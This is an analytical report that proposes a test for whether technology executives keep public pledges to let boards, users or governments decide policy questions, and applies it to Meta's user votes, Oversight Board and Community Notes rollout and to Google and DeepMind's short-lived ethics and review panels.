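# When technology executives say others should decide: their pledges and their companies' later decisions

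## What counts as deferring, and how a pledge can be checked

Technology executives make decisions that closely resemble political ones, such as what speech to take down, whether the police may buy a face-recognition product, and what an AI model will help a soldier do. They often say in public that such decisions should not be theirs. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Three months earlier Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had said he worried about a few powerful companies controlling AI. TechRadar quoted his remarks in the title of its article, *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*.

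A deference pledge is a public statement by a company's leader that someone outside management, here called the recipient, should decide a question of values or policy. The recipient can be part of the company. For example, a board of directors that can dismiss the chief executive qualifies, because the chief executive does not command it. Ordinary business decisions, such as hiring an auditor to check the company's accounts, do not count as deferring.

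### Two readings of the same statements

The generous reading of these pledges starts from the fact that nobody elected the executives who make them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) lists three things that democratic procedures can provide and a private company cannot easily provide for itself: legitimacy in the use of power, a spread of power that treats people as equals, and decisions that can be better because more people have a hand in them. Ovadya and colleagues also think that handing over some decisions is good business, since it costs a company less than a forced break-up, a collapse of public trust or a scramble to comply with new regulation. On this account, an executive can sincerely say "this should not be up to me" and still expect to benefit from handing over the decision.

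Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who works on technology policy at Stanford, is suspicious of technology executives' calls for regulation. In *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*, published in the Financial Times in 2023 and reposted by Today in the Markets, she argued that AI executives were repeating talking points that Mark Zuckerberg had used about social media and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed exchange FTX, had used about crypto. Her best evidence is that Altman welcomed regulation in testimony to Congress, threatened a few days later to pull OpenAI out of Europe because of regulation there, and then promised to open a European office after EU officials reacted badly to the threat. In an August 2023 interview, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Marietje Schaake on Unchecked AI as a Threat to Democracy*, she called his appeals for rules "calculated,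 and not necessarily genuine".

Others share her view. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes "fickle policy promises". Companies spent 2023 insisting that they were "pro-regulation", and the institute thinks they have since revealed their real position. In September 2026, when Altman and Amodei were both warning that their own models were dangerous, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to be courting public favour and setting the terms of their own safety rules ahead of US elections and stock-market listings. In the same story, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's pointed to its recent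 pause in training its most advanced models.

Most of Schaake's column attacks the claim that executives are the people best placed to regulate their own products, which is the opposite of deferring. She asks readers to imagine the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that finance is too complex for lawmakers, so banks should write their own rules against money laundering. An executive who says "leave it to us" and one who says "leave it to lawmakers" may want the same result, but only the second has said something that a later decision can contradict. The Altman sequence doesn't settle much by itself either, because someone can want a licensing agency in Washington and still dislike a particular law in Brussels. Telling whether he went back on his position or only objected to one law takes a longer record of who decided when a decision actually came up, with strict criteria for what to include.

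### What does not count

A company's promise about its own conduct is easily mistaken for deference, but the company still makes the decisions. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked the companies' published documents to see which had kept their commitments. Such promises may be very valuable, but they are not deference. The same is true of OpenAI's pause. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", which is a respectable position but leaves the decision with the company.

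General calls for regulation are harder to classify. Schaake complained to the Rockefeller Foundation that the word "regulation" currently "essentially means nothing", since the process can lead to almost any outcome. A call for regulation becomes a pledge when the speaker says who should decide and what they should decide. By that standard, Altman made a pledge on 16 May 2023. According to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, he told a Senate committee that AI projects beyond a set level of capability should need a licence from a new agency, which could also revoke it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, echoed him a few days later. Because the agency did not exist, Altman's statement was what economists call cheap talk, which he could make or go back on without consequences until a legislator tried to create the agency.

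Some statements sound like deference but only refuse responsibility. One example is "We only build the tool, and how people use it is for society to work out." The company has already decided to sell the tool, and the statement gives nobody else any power over that decision. One way to tell the difference is to ask what would happen if society said no. If nothing would change, the leader has refused responsibility for the decision without letting anyone else make it.

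### Who receives the decision, and whether it binds

Executives pledge to defer to the public, a government, outside experts, or a board that oversees the company. Each can have binding or advisory power. A binding decision must go into effect, while management may ignore an advisory one. For example, a user vote may be binding or may only survey opinion, and a government may pass a statute or only hold a hearing. An expert panel may have the power to stop a product or only to advise on it, and oversight boards differ in the same way.

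Ovadya and colleagues cut this more finely, with a scale modelled on the one engineers use for self-driving cars:

| Level | Who holds the decision |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company decides alone |
| 1 | A democratic process informs the company, which interprets the result as it likes |
| 2 | The process produces a finished decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it by a procedure set in advance |
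| 3 | The decision binds, and the company has no veto |
| 4 | A condition fixed in advance, such as the planned release of a new model, starts a binding process automatically |
| 5 | The process also governs itself, including when and how to hold further votes or assemblies |

The scale was written for democratic bodies, but it also fits experts and boards fairly well. Level 2 and below are advisory, and level 3 and above are binding. Level 2 still deserves more credit than level 1, because a company at level 2 has to issue a veto to get its own way, which people notice.

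Most of AI companies' attempts to involve the public rank low on the scale. In a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and a nonprofit asked around 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for its model Claude. Anthropic trained a research model on the results. Ovadya and colleagues report that it also used one of the clauses in training a model it released, and they class the exercise as informing the company. The journalist Garrison Lovely is more critical. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), he points out that the companies alone choose whether and how to use such input, and he agrees with critics who call it little more than "market research". Both descriptions are accurate. Whether the exercise disappoints depends on what the company said beforehand, so checking a pledge begins with its wording.

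### The test

Five steps take a pledge from the statement to a result.

1. Record what the leader said, word for word, and the date.
2. Identify the recipient, and whether its decision was to bind.
3. Find the next decision that falls within the pledge's scope.
4. Establish who in fact made that decision.
5. Assign one of five outcomes: kept, kept in part, bypassed, withdrawn or untested.

Without the word "next" in the third step, a critic could skip ahead to the one decision the company took back, and an admirer to one it left to others.

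Pellam, an invented company, sells a chatbot tutor to schools. On 3 March its chief executive tells a conference: "Whether our tutor discusses religion with children is not my call. A council of parents and teachers will decide, and we will do what it says." The recipient is a council of outsiders, and the words "we will do what it says" make its decision binding. Had she said "we will listen to them closely", the council would be advisory. In May Pellam raises its prices, and in June it lets the tutor talk about elections. Neither decision is within the pledge's scope, which is limited to religion. In September the engineers want the tutor to answer pupils who ask whether there is a god, and that is the next decision within scope. The council's minutes show a vote to allow it for pupils over fourteen. Pellam releases the change for those pupils only, so the pledge is kept.

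| Outcome | Meaning | At Pellam |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The recipient decided | The council set the rule and Pellam followed it |
| Kept in part | The recipient decided only some of the matters | The council set the age limit, but management alone chose which religions to cover |
| Bypassed | Management did not ask the recipient, or overruled it | Pellam released the feature and told the council a month later |
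| Withdrawn | The recipient lost the role | Pellam dissolved the council in August |
| Untested | No decision within scope has come up | Nobody has proposed any change on religion |

The label records who made the decision, so a pledge can be "kept" even if the council chose badly. If management hears out an advisory council and then overrules it, the pledge is "bypassed" even if management had the right to do so. Later decisions go through the same steps, so a pledge can move from "kept" to "withdrawn".

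Evidence is scarce for the fourth step. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with the White House commitments, whose wording didn't make clear how much a company had to do to fulfill them. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each using the commitments' own words. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams and whether it takes steps to protect children. They accepted only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024 and scored a zero wherever they found insufficient evidence, so a company could have kept its word and still received a zero. Deference pledges are a little easier to check because the recipient also knows whether the company asked. That advantage disappears if the recipient has signed a confidentiality agreement, and silence about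 who decided should leave open whether the company kept its pledge.

### Where the test gets difficult

Vague scope is the most common reason a pledge can't be checked. Altman's hope that people will "deeply control the future" names no recipient and no decision. Amodei's "legitimate democratic processes" names a type of recipient but no decision. Lovely compares that phrase with Amodei's other remarks from 2026. When CBS asked whether he would give the technology to the government, Amodei said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", then backed away from "handing over" and described "some kind of joint governance" that would take years to build. He had also suggested that representative governments might have input into Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, though not today, because legislatures are slow. Lovely takes this to mean that Amodei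 regards democracy as a nice-to-have. A milder reading is that he has described a direction but not yet pledged anything. Neither Altman nor Amodei specified a decision, so anyone who supplies one in order to check their statements is testing their own wording instead.

A good pledge would spell out what Ovadya and colleagues call the "scope of authority": the powers granted, the subjects they cover and any outside constraints. The authority can also expire, for example after two years or when a model passes a certain benchmark. But even a clearly defined scope can be narrow. Lovely's deeper objection is that companies ask the public how to adjust the technology, never whether to build it. A company could keep all its pledges without addressing that objection, so the record should include how large a decision the company handed over, as well as the outcome.

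Leaders may also change position because circumstances have changed. Schaake (2026), in a Financial Times column that *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, writes that American companies argued for years that binding rules would only help China, and that the US administration largely agreed and even tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws. After the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from its newest models, she writes, executives took a renewed interest in fair, predictable rules. She attributes the change to self-interest, and she is probably right about much of it. But someone who changes position after the facts change has not necessarily lied either time. It therefore helps to date everything and to note whether the leader announced the change and gave a reason or simply let the old statement lapse. The reason is recorded alongside the outcome but does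 not change it.

It is also not always clear whether an executive is speaking for the company. A chief executive on a podcast may be thinking aloud rather than making a commitment on the company's behalf. A statement counts for more when it also appears in a company policy, or when the speaker has the power to carry it out. Aronoff argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* (2026) that it suits technology executives for the public to discuss their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. That is a good reason to spend little time on whether an executive was sincere and more on what the company did next.

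Lobbying causes the most arguments. A company that asks for a law and then fights a bill is sometimes being two-faced, but it may simply want a different law. By July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had each published a plan for regulation. They agreed on independent testing and a US-led body but split over Washington's role, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. Any of them could oppose a bill that another supports and still want lawmakers to decide. A company that backs one binding bill over another leaves the decision with the legislature, but if it works against every binding version, the decision stays with management and "bypassed" is the fair label. Because a bill can also fail for reasons unrelated to the company, the label requires evidence of what the company did, not just the result of the vote.

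Preemption and super PACs come up repeatedly in this report. Preemption is a federal law or order that stops US states from applying their own rules. A company that asks for preemption together with a strict federal standard is asking to move the decision from one government to another, whereas a company that asks for preemption with no federal standard to replace the state rules is asking to make the decision itself again. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but may not give money to candidates. Its donors go beyond arguing over a clause in a bill and try to influence who will write the next one. Executives and investors can donate in their own names, which again raises the question of who speaks for the company.

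### Why famous cases give no success rate

Running the test on the best-known pledges would not show how often executives keep their word, because whether a pledge is kept affects whether the public hears about it. Suppose executives make 100 pledges and break 20, and reporters write about half of the broken ones but only one in twenty of the kept ones, because a council that meets and gets its way is less newsworthy. The public then hears of ten broken pledges and four kept ones, and concludes that executives break their word 71 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20. The error could also run the other way, since companies advertise the pledges they keep and people forget old conference remarks. Nobody keeps a list of all the pledges, so there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

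Wang and colleagues could calculate averages because they had 480 answers, 30 for each of sixteen signatories. Well-known deference pledges are useful in a different way, because they have extensive records. Readers can often see at which step a pledge failed, how much power the recipient held at that moment, and what the company would have given up by letting the recipient decide.

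## Meta: user votes, calls for regulation and the Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg has run Facebook since 2004 and has at different times offered to hand decisions about it to its users, an outside board and governments. The company, called Meta since 2021, has a longer record of such pledges than any of the new AI companies. The oldest pledge, to let users vote, was the most democratic on paper.

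### The user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service in a way that seemed to let it keep using people's photos and messages after they closed their accounts. Users protested, Facebook restored the old terms, and Zuckerberg promised users a vote on future changes. The result would bind the company if at least 30 per cent of active users took part, and would otherwise be advisory.

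When Facebook held its first user vote in April 2009, a binding result needed about 60 million voters, or 30 per cent of its roughly 200 million active users. About 665,000 people voted, a third of one per cent. Roughly three quarters approved the new terms, which Facebook adopted, so the vote did not show what would happen if users and management disagreed. In June 2012, 87 per cent of some 340,000 voters rejected a new privacy policy, but Facebook adopted it anyway.

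That November Facebook proposed new governing documents that abolished the votes, and its own rules required it to hold a vote on them. About 670,000 people took part, and 88 per cent of them preferred the old documents. By then Facebook had more than a billion users, so the vote would have bound the company only if around 300 million people had taken part. Facebook ended the votes in December 2012.

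Facebook kept its pledge in 2009, bypassed it in June 2012 and withdrew it six months later, without ever breaking the rule it had announced. The 30 per cent turnout threshold made this possible. Thirty per cent would be a poor turnout in a national election, but hardly anybody reads a website's terms of service, let alone votes on them. Facebook had a fair point that a few hundred thousand self-selected people should not bind a billion others. But it knew after the first vote how few people would take part, and it could have lowered the threshold or put the question to a random sample of users.

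### How the Oversight Board works

Zuckerberg returned to the problem in March 2018, in an interview with the news site Recode. He said he felt "fundamentally uncomfortable" sitting in an office in California and setting content policy for the whole world, and he wanted a way to set it that did not leave the decisions to him. The press had just reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained millions of users' personal details without their consent. The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* opens with that scandal and Facebook's failure to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar.

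The remark was incomplete as a pledge because it left out who should decide instead. Over the following months, Zuckerberg proposed giving the final say on what people may post to a body of outsiders, something like a supreme court. This body became the Oversight Board, which issued its first rulings in January 2021.

After exhausting Meta's own appeals, people can appeal to the Board if Meta has removed their post or refused to remove someone else's. The Board picks a small number of cases, and Meta must carry out its ruling on each post. The Board can also make policy recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may reject. Meta can also ask the Board for a "policy advisory opinion" on a broader question, which is not binding either.

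In 2023, the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence. Meta took down the video but declined the Board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back if it dislikes a ruling. According to the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Meta added $30 million to the trust, enough to fund the Board through 2027. Members are therefore fairly safe from punishment over any single case. The Board's future after 2027 still depends on whether Meta is willing to pay again, and the Board had already made what it called targeted budget cuts.

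The Board's decisions are binding but cover very few cases. In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Nearly half were summary decisions, short rulings on cases in which Meta had already admitted its mistake. No such body could review half a million posts a year in depth, so the Board chooses cases that raise a wider problem and tries to fix that problem through its recommendations. Most of its influence therefore comes from these recommendations, which Meta does not have to follow.

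### What the 74 per cent counts

By August 2025 the Board had made 317 recommendations. It reports that 74 per cent of them are implemented, in progress, or work that Meta says it already does. The annual report breaks the total down by status:

| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
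| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done it or already did it, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined, in some cases after a feasibility study | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out of its answer or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The rows add up to 315, and the first four come to 77 per cent. The Board does not explain why this differs slightly from its headline figure of 74 per cent. Meta has demonstrably carried out 19 per cent of the recommendations in full, or 34 per cent if partial implementation counts. The rest of the 74 per cent consists of work that Meta has yet to finish or that outsiders cannot check.

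The Board's data team does the counting and asks Meta for proof before putting a recommendation in the top two rows. This is better than taking the company's word, but the Board has an interest in the result, because its existence would be hard to justify if nobody listened to it. Meta keeps a separate tally. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. Meta has to respond to every recommendation, so this figure doesn't show how many it carried out.

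Meta also uses the label "complete" generously. The Board had asked it to give researchers who used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for tracking posts, access to the replacement within three weeks, and to provide as proof a list of those researchers and how long each had waited. Meta improved the application process, refused, on privacy grounds, to hand over the list, and marked the item complete. The Board had also asked for a survey in which at least 75 per cent of researchers said they could continue their work with the new tool. Meta described its improvements to the tool, reported no survey result, and marked that item complete too. Meta does label both recommendations "implementing in part", so a careful reader can tell that "complete" means it has stopped working on them.

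A percentage also counts every recommendation equally, although some have had large effects. The Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", used to cause more removals under Meta's rules than any other single word, because Meta treated it as praise whenever somebody applied it to a person on its list of dangerous individuals. The Board recommended allowing the word where the post showed no sign of violence or praise, and Meta agreed. After the change, the number of popular posts per day containing the word was 19.5 per cent higher. The Board compared the months before and after the change without a control group, so events in the Middle East may explain some of the rise. But the old rule had affected millions of people's speech, and Meta dropped it because outsiders objected.

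Meta also adopted the Board's advice to label AI-made images and videos, and to let people avoid a penalty for a first minor offence by completing a short lesson on the rules. Nearly 3 million people started the lesson in three months. These improvements are sensible, but neither required Meta to give up anything its management badly wanted.

### January 2025

On 7 January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the White House, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. Meta loosened its hate-speech rules at the same time. According to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), the company dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on calling women "household objects or property". It also stopped scanning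 proactively for violations it considered less severe. Zuckerberg said the old approach had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship", but the company gave no examples or error rates.

Meta did not consult the Board before ending fact-checking in the US. Bizberg and Koziner, communications scholars in Peru and Argentina, describe the move as one Meta made outside the Board. Three months later, in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, the Board published its first decisions to address the changes. It complained that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had not said publicly whether it had studied the effects on human rights beforehand.

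Meta was entitled to do this, because the Board's decisions are binding only on individual posts. But Zuckerberg's 2018 remark was about his discomfort with making policy, and here he changed policy for billions of people, so the right label is "bypassed".

Meta's management decided by itself to shift power from fact-checkers to users, and how much power to give them. Users had no vote on either decision, so the change did not fulfill Zuckerberg's pledge. He could argue that he was still giving up power, since Meta would police less speech and users would write the notes. That argument has some merit, because letting ordinary people judge misleading posts is arguably more democratic than relying on a small group of professional fact-checkers.

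In its April decisions, the Board ordered Meta to take down two anti-migrant posts and three that had called for violence during the British riots of 2024. It could only make recommendations about the new rules themselves, which it did in some of the 17 it issued. One was that Meta should keep comparing the speed, accuracy and volume of user notes with those of professional fact-checks. Meta was still "assessing feasibility" at the end of the year.

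### Asking for advice on Community Notes

Meta calls the new system Community Notes and built it on open-source code from X, Elon Musk's social network. Volunteers write short notes that add context to a post and link to a source, and other volunteers rate them. Meta publishes a note only if enough volunteers who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. An algorithm identifies these volunteers from their past ratings. A note doesn't limit how far the post spreads, whereas a fact-checker's "false" rating can.

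In April 2025 the Board offered to advise on Meta's approach to fact-checking outside the United States. That autumn Meta asked it a narrower question. In its *Community Notes PAO*, Meta asks which features of a country should rule out using Community Notes there, and how to weigh them against each other. It suggested a few, including weak press freedom and low digital literacy. It did not ask whether fact-checking works or which system works better, so the Board made no recommendation on whether to keep the fact-checkers, which left that decision with Meta.

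The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* came out on 26 March 2026. Meta had given the Board only some headline figures, in confidence, so most of its evidence came from X. One study of X found that notes appeared on average 65.7 hours after the post, long after most people had seen it. Another found that only 8.3 per cent of proposed notes were published, and Meta had reported a similar figure, 6 per cent, for its own system. During the British riots, five prominent accounts that spread false claims on X posted 1,060 times, and only one of those posts received a note.

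The Board did not oppose expansion. It thought notes could help free expression, since they add information without removing anything, and it set conditions that depend on the country:

- **Repressive governments.** Meta should leave these countries out of the initial rollout until it can show that it protects contributors' identities. It should have people attack its own system to look for leaks, and it needs a clear policy for when the police ask for data.
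- **Organised disinformation.** Countries with a history of large disinformation networks should also stay out at first, because a coordinated group could vote misleading notes up and accurate ones down.
- **Crisis or long conflict.** Meta should not introduce notes there.
- **Elections.** Where the risks are high and Meta's safeguards prove inadequate, it should not introduce notes before or during a major election.

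The Board set further conditions on language, internet access and countries whose divisions are too complicated for the algorithm. It added that its guidance "cannot be absolute". It expected Meta to test the system in each market before launching it there. It also asked for a report every six months during the initial expansion, with the criteria Meta was using and evidence of how it had applied them to each country.

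Meta replied that it would implement this "in part". It intended to update the Board on "any criteria we consider", which "may include a risk matrix". It accepted that it should give more weight to harms that notes might cause directly, but did not commit to leaving out any country or to the six-month schedule. Even full implementation would have guaranteed less than it seems, because the Board had said it would count the recommendation as done once Meta submitted its first report. Meta could meet that condition with a report explaining why it had decided to launch in Nicaragua.

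### Does the Latin American test breach the advice?

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 countries, from Mexico to Argentina. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in the Buenos Aires Times, states that people in those countries can sign up as contributors, but the public will not see their notes during the test and fact-checking will continue. AFP is one of Meta's paid fact-checkers in the region and so has a stake in the outcome, as do most of the test's critics. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, says 14 in the region take part in Meta's fact-checking programme.

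Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026) quotes Meta's plan to start publishing notes and "transitioning our third-party fact checking program" once it is confident in the product. The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checkers, says Meta is disregarding the Oversight Board's advice. It points out that Nicaragua has abolished elections and locks up dissidents, that El Salvador and Ecuador have well-documented disinformation networks, and that Venezuela has long been unstable. In its response to the test, the Oversight Board (2026) acknowledged that its risk factors "certainly exist in some of the countries".

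The test still does not breach the Board's advice, which was about where to launch. The Board expected Meta to test first, and credited it with following the recommendation to test carefully and monitor the results before expanding. Nobody in Nicaragua has yet seen a note, and no fact-checker has lost a contract because of the test. Meta also left out Brazil, which was about to hold a presidential election. That fits the Board's advice on elections, whatever Meta's reason was.

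The test conflicts in one respect with the purpose of the Board's advice, which was to leave out repressive countries because their governments might identify and punish contributors. That danger begins when someone in Managua signs up and writes a note, even if the public never sees it. The Board attached its privacy conditions to the rollout but not to the test, which looks like a gap in the opinion. In September, the Board was still waiting for Meta to provide its criteria and describe any measures to reduce the risks.

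Meta's choice of countries is also odd, given that it had just received a list of risk factors. The 16 countries are all of Spanish-speaking Latin America except Cuba and the Dominican Republic, so Meta seems to have chosen them by language. The Board had advised Meta to begin cautiously in places similar to those where it already had data, and a test in Uruguay, Chile and Costa Rica would have been easier to defend.

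The most important part of the Board's advice will not be tested until Meta starts publishing notes, country by country. If Meta publishes them in Nicaragua without showing that it can protect contributors, it will have overruled the Board. In the United States, Meta went from testing notes to publishing them in three weeks, and it closed the fact-checking programme at the same time.

The evidence so far on whether the switch would be a good idea is discouraging. Meta says it has 1.4 million contributors in the United States, who have produced more than 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares this with the 49 million pieces of content that carried a fact-checking label in the European Union in 2025. The comparison favours fact-checking because Meta's software automatically copies a label to every duplicate of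 a post, while each note belongs to one post. But that copying is also an advantage of labels, since false stories usually spread as copies. In a fairer comparison, which Engadget takes from the publication Indicator, only 3 per cent of Instagram posts debunked by AFP's American bureau had also received a note.

Mündges's most useful complaint is that Meta has not announced what result would lead it to keep professional fact-checkers in any of the 16 countries. Unless Meta sets a standard in advance, it can call almost any outcome a success, and the Board will have nothing to hold it to.

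### The Board's case for itself

The Board's members don't claim to run Meta, and Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) reports that they acknowledged "frustrations" in a review of their first five years. The same article quotes Jan Penfrat, a digital-rights campaigner, who thinks effective oversight would need a much larger and quicker body, able to change how the platforms themselves work.

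The Oversight Board's members claim that Meta behaves better with them than it would without them. In their April 2025 decisions, they wrote that debate on immigration and abortion and criticism of political leaders stay on Meta's platforms because of the Board. They also credit the Board with making Meta more open about government requests to remove posts. In the Board's *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, they ask who makes these decisions at other platforms and who checks the effect on users' rights. This is their best argument, because the realistic alternative to the Board is probably no board at all. Without one, nobody outside Meta would have reviewed the "shaheed" rule or published conditions for Community Notes.

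The Board can also criticise Meta in public with more authority than most outsiders, because it has seen the company's answers. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) rebuked Meta for removing the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, before the midterm elections, and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's President Lula during his country's election. It added that Meta still has no public measures of how well it protects elections. The Board had asked for them in June 2023, because of failures in Meta's handling of Brazil's previous presidential election. Three years is a long delay, but without the Board there would be no public record of the request.

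Meta's conduct toward the Board has not matched its praise. Turner calls the Board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight" and cites the Community Notes opinion as an example of its influence. She wrote this a week before the opinion came out, when Meta had not yet received the advice.

### The call for government rules

Zuckerberg made his pledge to governments in March 2019, when he wrote in the Washington Post that the internet needed new rules on harmful content, election integrity, privacy, and data portability (the ability to move one's data between services). He was more specific than most executives who ask for regulation. For example, he wanted common standards for verifying who is behind a political advertisement, and he hoped more countries would adopt privacy laws like the European Union's.

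The EU later passed a law on political advertising. Meta called its requirements unworkable and stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in October 2025. This is a strange end to the pledge, but Meta didn't break it, because the legislature decided and Meta obeyed by leaving the market. Zuckerberg's change of position is much clearer on harmful content. In 2019 he wanted governments to help set the standards. In January 2025 he accused Europe of "institutionalizing censorship" and said he would work with Trump to push back against governments that wanted more content removed. European law still applies to Meta, so he has not taken the decision away from anyone, but he no longer invites governments to help make it.

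Meta also increased its spending on federal lobbying, from under $17 million in 2019 to more than $24 million in 2024. Some of that money supported bills that would make app stores check their users' ages, which would put the duty on Apple and Google. Meta was still asking lawmakers to decide, though these bills would not cost it much.

In 2025 Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one for state elections across the country, and said it would put tens of millions of dollars into them. Like Leading the Future, a separate super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund, they support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Zuckerberg's 2019 pledge covered four areas, and AI was not among them, so this spending does not break it. But a similar pledge about AI would now mean less, because Meta would be deferring to legislators it had helped to elect.

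## Google and DeepMind: ethics panels and the limits on weapons work

Google has also set up panels to oversee its technology, though none lasted nearly as long as Meta's Oversight Board. It agreed to the first when it bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014. Press reports at the time said DeepMind's three founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Demis Hassabis, the founder who still runs the laboratory, later said Google had also agreed to keep the technology out of military use.

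### An ethics board without public members

In 2019 the magazine 1843 reported that a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, backed the first condition. The agreement gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built, meaning a system with all human cognitive abilities. On paper, this was a much larger concession than any Meta has made to its Oversight Board.

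Neither company ever published the members' names. One of the magazine's sources said all three DeepMind founders had seats. Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk describes a single meeting of a DeepMind safety council, held in 2015 at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Google's chairman and one of its founders attended, as did the investor Reid Hoffman. By the end of that year Musk had co-founded a rival laboratory, OpenAI, and Hoffman had helped fund it. It is unclear whether this council was the board described in the contract, but neither seems to have been made up of disinterested outsiders.

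The pledge counts as untested, because DeepMind has not announced that it has built AGI. If it does, the public will have no way to tell whether the board still exists.

DeepMind's founders seem to have thought the board wasn't enough, since they spent years asking Google for legal independence. According to the Wall Street Journal, they wanted a structure like those nonprofits use because they believed no single corporation should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks in 2021, and the Journal reported that an ethics board of mostly Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

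The founders lost their leverage when they sold DeepMind to Google in January 2014, because they could no longer refuse the deal. They were now Google's employees, and DeepMind relied on Google to cover its losses, which were about £477 million in 2019 alone. Nobody outside Google could enforce the original conditions.

### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

DeepMind's second panel was much more open than its first. By 2016 the company was working with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient's kidneys may be failing. The trust had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom did not know, and Britain's data protection regulator later ruled that the trust had broken the law.

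In July 2016 DeepMind invited a group of public figures to examine its health work and publish a report every year. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the group, and its members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. The group could criticise DeepMind but not stop it.

In their first report, in 2017, the reviewers criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free for its lack of clarity. They also hired a security firm to look for weaknesses in DeepMind's systems. In their second report, in June 2018, they asked how DeepMind Health planned to make money and what would protect its promises if its parent company, Alphabet, ordered it to break them.

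Five months later DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into Google. It said the panel was unlikely to still be the right structure, because it had designed the panel for a British business and Streams was now part of a global one. The panel ended with the move, so this pledge was kept for two years and then withdrawn. DeepMind gave a reasonable explanation for ending this panel, but Google could have replaced it with a larger one. Instead, the scrutiny ended just as the event the reviewers had worried about took place.

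The hospitals were in a stronger position than the reviewers because they had contracts. When Google took over the work in 2019, it needed each trust to agree to the transfer. Most agreed, but the hospital in Yeovil declined.

### The council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would discuss hard questions about AI, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions. The members included a philosopher, a former US deputy secretary of state and several computer scientists.

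More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, from the council. They cited her opposition to legal protections for transgender people and her views on immigration and climate change. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had never met, and said it was "going back to the drawing board".

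The immediate cause was clearly the dispute over members. Google wanted a range of political views, which was reasonable for a company whose users include conservatives. The petitioners thought that someone who opposed protections for a minority should not advise on software that could discriminate against that minority. No choice of eight people would have satisfied everyone, and Google made the problem worse by picking all eight itself. Nobody could say whom James represented or who had the right to replace her. Facebook, which was designing its Oversight Board at the time, chose four co-chairs and then selected the other members jointly with them. People still complained about the members, but Facebook could share the blame with the co-chairs.

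A quarrel over two seats ended the council. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, but it never announced a successor with a public membership and a regular schedule. It could have asked universities or civil-rights groups to nominate members, or drawn them by lot from a pool of qualified people. The lack of a replacement suggests that Google didn't want one very much. Google also lost little by ending the council, which could only advise and whose four meetings a year would have covered a tiny share of the company's decisions about AI.

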